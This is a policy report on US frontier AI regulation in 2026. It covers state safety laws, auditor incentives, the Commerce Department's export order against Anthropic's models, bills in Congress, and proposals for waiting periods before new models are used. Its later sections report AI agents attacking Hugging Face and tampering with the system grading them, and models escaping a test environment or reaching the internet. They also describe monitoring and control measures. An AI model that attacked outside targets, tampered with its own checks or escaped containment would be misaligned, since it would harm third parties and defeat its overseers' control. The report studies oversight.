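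Under the three laws that passed, the $400 million company must publish a short notice with each model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risks. The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so a state would have to punish the smaller company under some other law. Its safety staff have more power in California, where they can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns, according to Wilson Sonsini.

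The $600 million company must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model, and normally send each state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It must also register in New York and Illinois, pay a share of those states' costs of running the scheme, and, from 2028, hire an auditor. If all this cost $20 million a year, as in the earlier example of fixed costs, it would take 3.3% of the company's revenue, compared with 0.04% for a competitor with revenue of $50 billion. The threshold protects companies below it but leaves those just above it at a disadvantage to much larger competitors.

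The penalties also deter the largest companies much less. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so bad publicity probably matters more to it than the fine.

Revenue can also be a poor guide to a developer's resources. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would not count as a large developer until January 2029. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell could stay below the threshold for years, unless a bigger company controlled it.

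### What an auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to determine whether a developer has complied with its provisions on frameworks and disclosures. The audit report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework. Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended.

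A compliance audit goes further than a paperwork check but does not test the model itself. For example, a framework might say that the company will test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and will withhold the model if it scores too high. Someone checking paperwork would look for the policy and the test results. A good compliance auditor would also interview the testers, confirm that they tested the version the company released, and find out who approved it. Neither would necessarily discover that the questions were too easy, or that the testers had made little effort to get around the model's refusals. Someone would have to test the model again to find those problems.

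The law entitles auditors to the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but does not clearly let them run their own tests. A developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The European Commission's evaluators can demand much more, including a model's weights. An evaluator embedded in the company would have closer access to its daily work.

A company writes the framework it will be audited against, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. All three states have this problem, because each can penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks. Public criticism of vague promises may discourage companies from doing this, but legislators could prevent it more directly by setting minimum standards for tests.

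Some of SB 1047's audit provisions were stronger than Illinois's. The state would have written binding rules for auditors and could have fined those who deliberately or recklessly broke them, and the attorney general could have demanded an unredacted report. Illinois relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although there are few established standards for auditing frontier AI. Its penalties apply only to developers, who may redact the copy of the report they give to officials.

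### When the company chooses its auditor

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The state already required many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

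The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

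Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

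The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

Illinois has adopted none of the three main features. The developer chooses the auditor and pays it directly, and the law provides for no independent repeat checks. It does forbid the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it bars developers from tying payment to the result. Those rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. That incentive may be stronger in AI than in Gujarat, because there are so few large developers that an auditor might have only two clients and lose half its business if one left.

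Proposals elsewhere would change who may act as an auditor. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia is studying a system of independent verification organisations, and that a draft federal bill would license such organisations. Licensing could remove incompetent or dishonest auditors, but developers would still hire their own auditors under the federal draft.

AI audits are harder to check than Gujarat's pollution audits, in which a second engineer could repeat a measurement and compare it with a legal limit. An AI auditor has to judge whether a company's controls are adequate, and two honest auditors might disagree. A second team could still re-examine part of an audit or rerun a few tests. Random assignment would also require a pool of qualified auditors without conflicts of interest, which may take time to develop.

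Central payment would be much simpler. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could collect the auditors' fees in the same way. The state could then choose the auditors itself, even before there were enough to assign at random.

### Regulating by size or by danger

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 53 should look at a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. The experts Newsom consulted after his veto had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The argument is a good one, even though large technology companies have an obvious interest in seeing smaller competitors bear the same costs.

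Even without the revenue test, the state laws would not have covered DeepSeek, and neither would SB 1047. The company reports that the model underlying its R1 system used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier for the EU's threshold, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws.

A test based on capability could catch such a model, but it is harder to apply. A company knows its revenue before it starts training, and officials can check its accounts, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists, and even then the results depend partly on the testers' skill. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The law directs it to favour simple tests that outsiders can verify and developers can apply in advance,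 criteria that all count against capability tests.

Cost is another difficulty. Suppose 300 small developers each release one model a year, three of those models are dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $150 million, or $50 million for each dangerous one found. That would be worthwhile if finding each one prevented at least a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster. But a start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to spend a tenth of it on the test.

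Testing in two stages would be cheaper. If a $20,000 screening test picked out 30 models for a full evaluation and missed no dangerous ones, the total cost would fall to $21 million, or $7 million for each dangerous model. The state could pay for the screening, or charge large developers for it, so that newcomers did not have to pay.

States could also use different thresholds for different duties. Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding who must write frameworks and pay for annual audits, because those duties impose a fixed cost, but it is a poor basis for deciding who must protect a dangerous model from theft or withhold it from release. Lawsuits are a weak substitute for these last two duties if the company could not pay the damages. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, any testing has to happen before publication.

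## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

State lawmakers did not give officials the power to block dangerous models, and in June 2026 no federal law clearly gave anyone that power. The Commerce Department nevertheless used export rules, meant mainly for goods and technical secrets, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Federal officials then decided when OpenAI could release its next model to the public. In August they finished a set of review rules, which they have kept secret.

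### From testing agreements to an export order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House intervened informally in how Anthropic deployed it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that officials had no legal authority to block the model and no threshold for deciding when to try.

In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

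President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The final order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

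The order sets no date for public release, although many people took it to mean a 30-day review beforehand. It also doesn't define "trusted partner". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that models could escape review if developers decline to take part or officials define the category narrowly. A model with modest cyber skills might not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

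The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. Selected partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. |
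| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone. |
| 26 June | The department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI limits its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group at the government's request. |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls. Fable 5 returns the next day, 19 days after the order. |
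| 8–9 July | The government approves a general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI goes ahead. |
| 4 August | Officials discuss the review framework with AI companies at the White House, with no plans to publish it. |

### How a rule about foreigners turned a model off for everyone

Export law requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explain how the department applied it to a chatbot:

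1. An export can happen inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a deemed export.
2. The department can demand a licence by private letter. An "is informed" letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and takes effect without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
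3. The letter to Anthropic treated access to a model as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and this included people living in America and its own employees.
4. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Any conversation might have been an illegal export, so the only way to comply immediately was to turn both models off for everyone.

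The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

The third step is the weakest legally. People who use Fable 5 exchange text with it but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export law if no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also restricted citizens of every foreign country, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

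The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard Law Review is sceptical because export rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He thinks export law clearly suits a model's weights and arguably covers dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack.

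A court may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but the department lifted the controls a week later. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they judged the evidence badly.

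### The government's case and the critics'

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. An anonymous official described the order to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If officials sincerely feared serious cyberattacks, they could not have waited months for a new regulation, or longer for a new law.

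Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different account, saying that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that other public models could do what the researchers had demonstrated. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

Anthropic later trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The order therefore led to a stronger safeguard, but it probably did little to reduce the overall danger if attackers could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that officials had assessed the risk themselves, but they have not published that assessment. He also said that no other department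 had to review the decision, according to S&P Global (2026).

Critics objected even more to the lack of a known standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Anthropic had asked for the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

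Instead, it negotiated privately. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, teams to work on shared government priorities, and computing power. Some of this will probably improve safety. But Anthropic made the promises under pressure, and a start-up might have no spare staff or computing power to offer. Anthropic could also keep selling its older models, while a company with only one model would have lost 19 days of revenue, or about 5% of a year's.

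The government and Anthropic already had a bad relationship. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it usually applies to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This does not show that the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials were treating Anthropic like other companies.

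OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to end it. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying officials had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system, which seems fair because a developer that skips the review now risks losing its product.

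### A rulebook only some companies have seen

The companies at the White House on 4 August included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described some of the framework based on accounts from people familiar with it. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During a review, the model stays in a secure environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Limiting their access could be valuable because companies often use new models internally before selling them, and many proposed rules don't cover that period.

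One source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller laboratories worry that the leading firms will influence the rules and then advertise their models as approved by the government. The studies of European privacy law suggest this fear is reasonable, since some customers there seem to have chosen large suppliers partly to reduce their legal risk. Just Security argues that leading firms may prefer private deals with officials to a public law if they are confident of their own access.

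The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear losing customers to closed models that have official approval. The exclusion is odd from a safety perspective, because a review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward. A voluntary American process would not have covered the Chinese developers of many leading open models, but it could have included American developers.

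The government may have good reason to keep some of the framework secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers would learn which abilities worried officials most. But officials could disclose which kinds of model they review, how long they may take and who decides. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that even the framework's coverage was unclear to the public. Congress voted for nuclear secrecy in 1946 but has never voted on secrecy for this framework.

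The objections come from more than one side of politics. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, told Nolan that the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" looked likely to be more arbitrary than the Biden approach it had replaced.

### What an unreviewable power would allow

A government that can secretly delay any model can hold back its critics' products without banning them. The Center for American Progress imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee, so that only one party could campaign with the best models. Officials could also approve one company's model and delay a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the first company. Or they could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release.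 The administration has already issued a public order against what it calls "woke AI", but secret demands would be harder to challenge.

The government also wants to use these models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told national-security agencies to work with developers to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Officials could therefore withhold a model from the public while using it for surveillance, including of political opponents. Even an honest intelligence agency would have mixed motives. If the NSA used a new model to find unknown flaws in common software, it could keep some secret for spying instead of helping companies repair them, which is the purpose of the clearinghouse created by Trump's order.

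Nobody has shown publicly that officials did any of these things in 2026. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6.

But the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring when the process is secret. OpenAI complied with a request, so there was no order for a court to overturn. A company might also soften its model's answers because it expects to need approval later. Officials would then not have to ask, and there would be no record for a journalist or judge to find.

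### Limits on the power to block

Most of the proposed remedies would keep an emergency power but require officials to explain how they use it. Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly suggested that the government be able to block a model if outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

The Atlantic Council's plan is the most detailed. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the level of danger that justifies a restriction, the notice a company gets and the procedure for an appeal. CAISI would assess models, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written findings. Before pulling a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order to pull the model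 would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 episode, which ended sooner than that. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain why this model was more dangerous than the others on sale. "Ongoing harm" is too strict a test for an emergency power, because officials with convincing evidence of a coming attack could not act until it had begun. "Imminent harm" would be a better test, provided officials had to support it with evidence.

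The Atlantic Council also warns against triggering reviews based on information that companies volunteer. Developers that expect to be punished for reporting a weakness have a reason to stop reporting. Nuclear operators share their mistakes with the industry's own inspectors partly because those reports stay private. A government that can shut a product down will find it harder to win the same trust.

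Judicial review would let companies contest a restriction before an independent judge. The Center for American Progress would also require disclosure and let Congress vote to override a restriction. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy need not prevent a hearing. Delay is a bigger problem, since a company could win its case after the model had become obsolete.

Free-speech law offers one way to limit delay. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. A censor must quickly either allow the film or go to court and prove that the film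 is not protected speech, and the court must rule promptly.

Under this approach, an AI developer could release its model after a fixed number of days unless the government had persuaded a judge to stop it. American drug law worked a little like this before 1962 and had the same weakness, because a busy agency's failure to object is poor evidence that a product is safe. That would matter for a model capable of mass harm, so the government would need enough evaluators to finish their review before the deadline.

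### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had produced three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described the emergency power in the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July.

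| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators embedded in companies |
| When a release needs permission | No general approval | Always, for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and officials can block them |
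| Ground for blocking | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | No approval | Unacceptable danger |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, in the July version | Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. *The Frontier Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) gives the July definition of a catastrophic risk, which must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Officials would have struggled to show that Fable 5 met that test if, as Anthropic said, weaker models could do the same things. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) describes a new under secretary who would make rules after public consultation, in contrast to the private letters of June. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

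The July bill also tried to cover well-funded laboratories with modest sales, which the state laws can miss. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill counted a developer as large if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory with no revenue could still have fallen outside this definition, however much it had spent. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

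The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current secret practice into an open licensing system. This would help the public more, but a slow regulator could still damage a company as much as a hostile one. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators to test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, and would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time companies will probably have replaced their leading models.

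The usual law on agency decisions would let a company challenge a final order under any of these bills in federal court, unless Congress ruled that out. That would be an improvement on export control. An appeal is most useful against an emergency order, which a judge can suspend while hearing the case. It is less useful under the MONITOR Act if the regulator fails to answer an application, so a licensing law needs a deadline for answering and a rule for what happens when officials miss it.

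All three bills leave the power to block releases with the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the June letter. Trahan has argued for a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and the Commerce Department is more open than the NSA. But the president can fire its secretary at will, so the bills would prevent favouritism mainly through public standards and the courts.

The bills also face political obstacles. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced state safety laws. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state rules, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding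 a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need Trump's signature or considerable Republican support. In September Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

### Investigating afterwards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used an older kind of power by issuing subpoenas to AI companies. An FTC subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents, such as records of safety incidents, and its executives to testify.

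The FTC already had the authority for this, because it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. A company of any size may be deceiving its customers if it promises strong safeguards and does not provide them. The agency has to identify a violation, and a company can ask a court to narrow a subpoena or overturn an order. Commerce Department officials had to do much less before Fable 5 became unavailable.

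But the models stay on sale while the FTC investigates, which may take years. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it usually obtains an order about future conduct and seeks penalties if the company violates that order. Still, an investigation is expensive and an order could force a developer to change its products, so the threat may influence companies before a case ends.

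The FTC can be selective too. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, and a subpoena imposes legal costs even on a company that has done nothing wrong. Those costs would burden small firms most. Still, a company under investigation can keep selling its product while it defends itself, which Anthropic could not do in June.

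## Slowing frontier AI: waiting periods, delays and how much time they buy

The state laws and federal bills deal mostly with what a developer must disclose about an individual model, or whether officials may block it. During 2026, people who build frontier models began asking for a way to slow the whole field.

### Why the call came from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They also wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The letter now has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

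The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The biologists who wrote to *Science* in 1974 went further and named experiments their colleagues should stop at once.

The main concern in the letter is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then build the next. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how much faster research is going, because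 researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results. But according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, several forecasters brought their predictions forward after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on work inside Anthropic.

Amodei also wanted to slow down because of break-ins during testing. In the worst of these, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Other companies, including Anthropic, had milder incidents. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control,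 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that outsiders could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The last step was to seek co-ordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

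Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers now worry about. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Collingridge's dilemma also implies that a pause can come too early to be useful.

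In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
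- **Testing and audits:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A waiting period:** for 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait.
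- **Safety to match capability:** officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that had passed a set level of ability without adequate safeguards.

The power to stop training goes well beyond the state laws. Amodei wants a defined procedure for using these powers, to avoid secret judgements like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

Amodei also wants regulation to add to liability rather than replace it. A company that complied with every rule would still owe damages if it had failed to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is the opposite of the Supreme Court's ruling on approved medical devices, and it fits Shavell's finding that regulation and liability often work best together. It would not solve the judgment-proof problem. Amodei would make federal law a minimum and let states go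 further in most areas.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a proposal a few hours later. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

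### Promises to let outsiders check

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

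The accord is voluntary, though the signatories agreed that putting its terms into law might later make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or standard method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

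Embedded evaluators could make such promises easier to check. Anthropic has started working with some, and Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would also give outsiders employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
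| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run only, with a broader study still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

These serious studies address important questions, but none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before discussing anything of substance with them, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with something embarrassing to report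 would probably stay quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

An evaluator who also works for a company's competitors could accidentally leak its trade secrets. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, manage a similar problem under legal duties of confidentiality. The European Commission can already demand this kind of access, while OpenAI's evaluators have to negotiate for it.

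### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These pauses gave engineers time to fix specific faults. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

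Anthropic announced a different kind of delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic says no incident prompted the decision. It is using the time to protect its models' weights from theft and to improve alignment, and it may delay further if progress by January is too slow. It has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred more. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

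After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, the company may use the model for safety and security work.

Outsiders cannot easily verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The blog also found the delay mentioned in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, a month before the essay. That supports the claim that the delay is real, because a company can face legal action for a false statement to investors. The filing date also means the delay was not a new concession in November.

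### What a waiting period stops

A legislature would have to settle several details that Anthropic can now decide for itself. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses them. A developer would start the waiting period by sending an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety tests. The wait would begin at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults appear only in long tasks or when many models work together. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

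The company could keep training the model during the wait. Pausing training too would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Better methods would also accumulate during the pause, and the company could then apply them all at once.

The line between safety research and capability research is harder to enforce than the date. A model that finds errors in code can make a company's systems more secure and also speed up its next training run. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company decides where that line falls. A law could require firms to log what they use a new model for, and embedded evaluators could inspect the logs if they had enough access.

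The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the reasoning is that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. The rule would give outside researchers an early look at every important model. However, some models are dangerous in public hands for reasons that have little to do with building a successor, such as the help they could give a novice making a weapon. Patel's rule would pressure a company to release such a model so that it could continue its research.

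### How much time it buys

During a waiting period, the researchers keep working with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is usually only a little worse than the new one. They lose the difference in speed between the two models.

Suppose each new model takes six months of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once a company can use it. The table shows when four successive models would be ready.

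| New model | Ready with no wait | Ready with a two-month wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| B | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |
| C | Month 10.5 | Month 12.5 | 2 months |
| D | Month 11.25 | Month 14 | 2.75 months |

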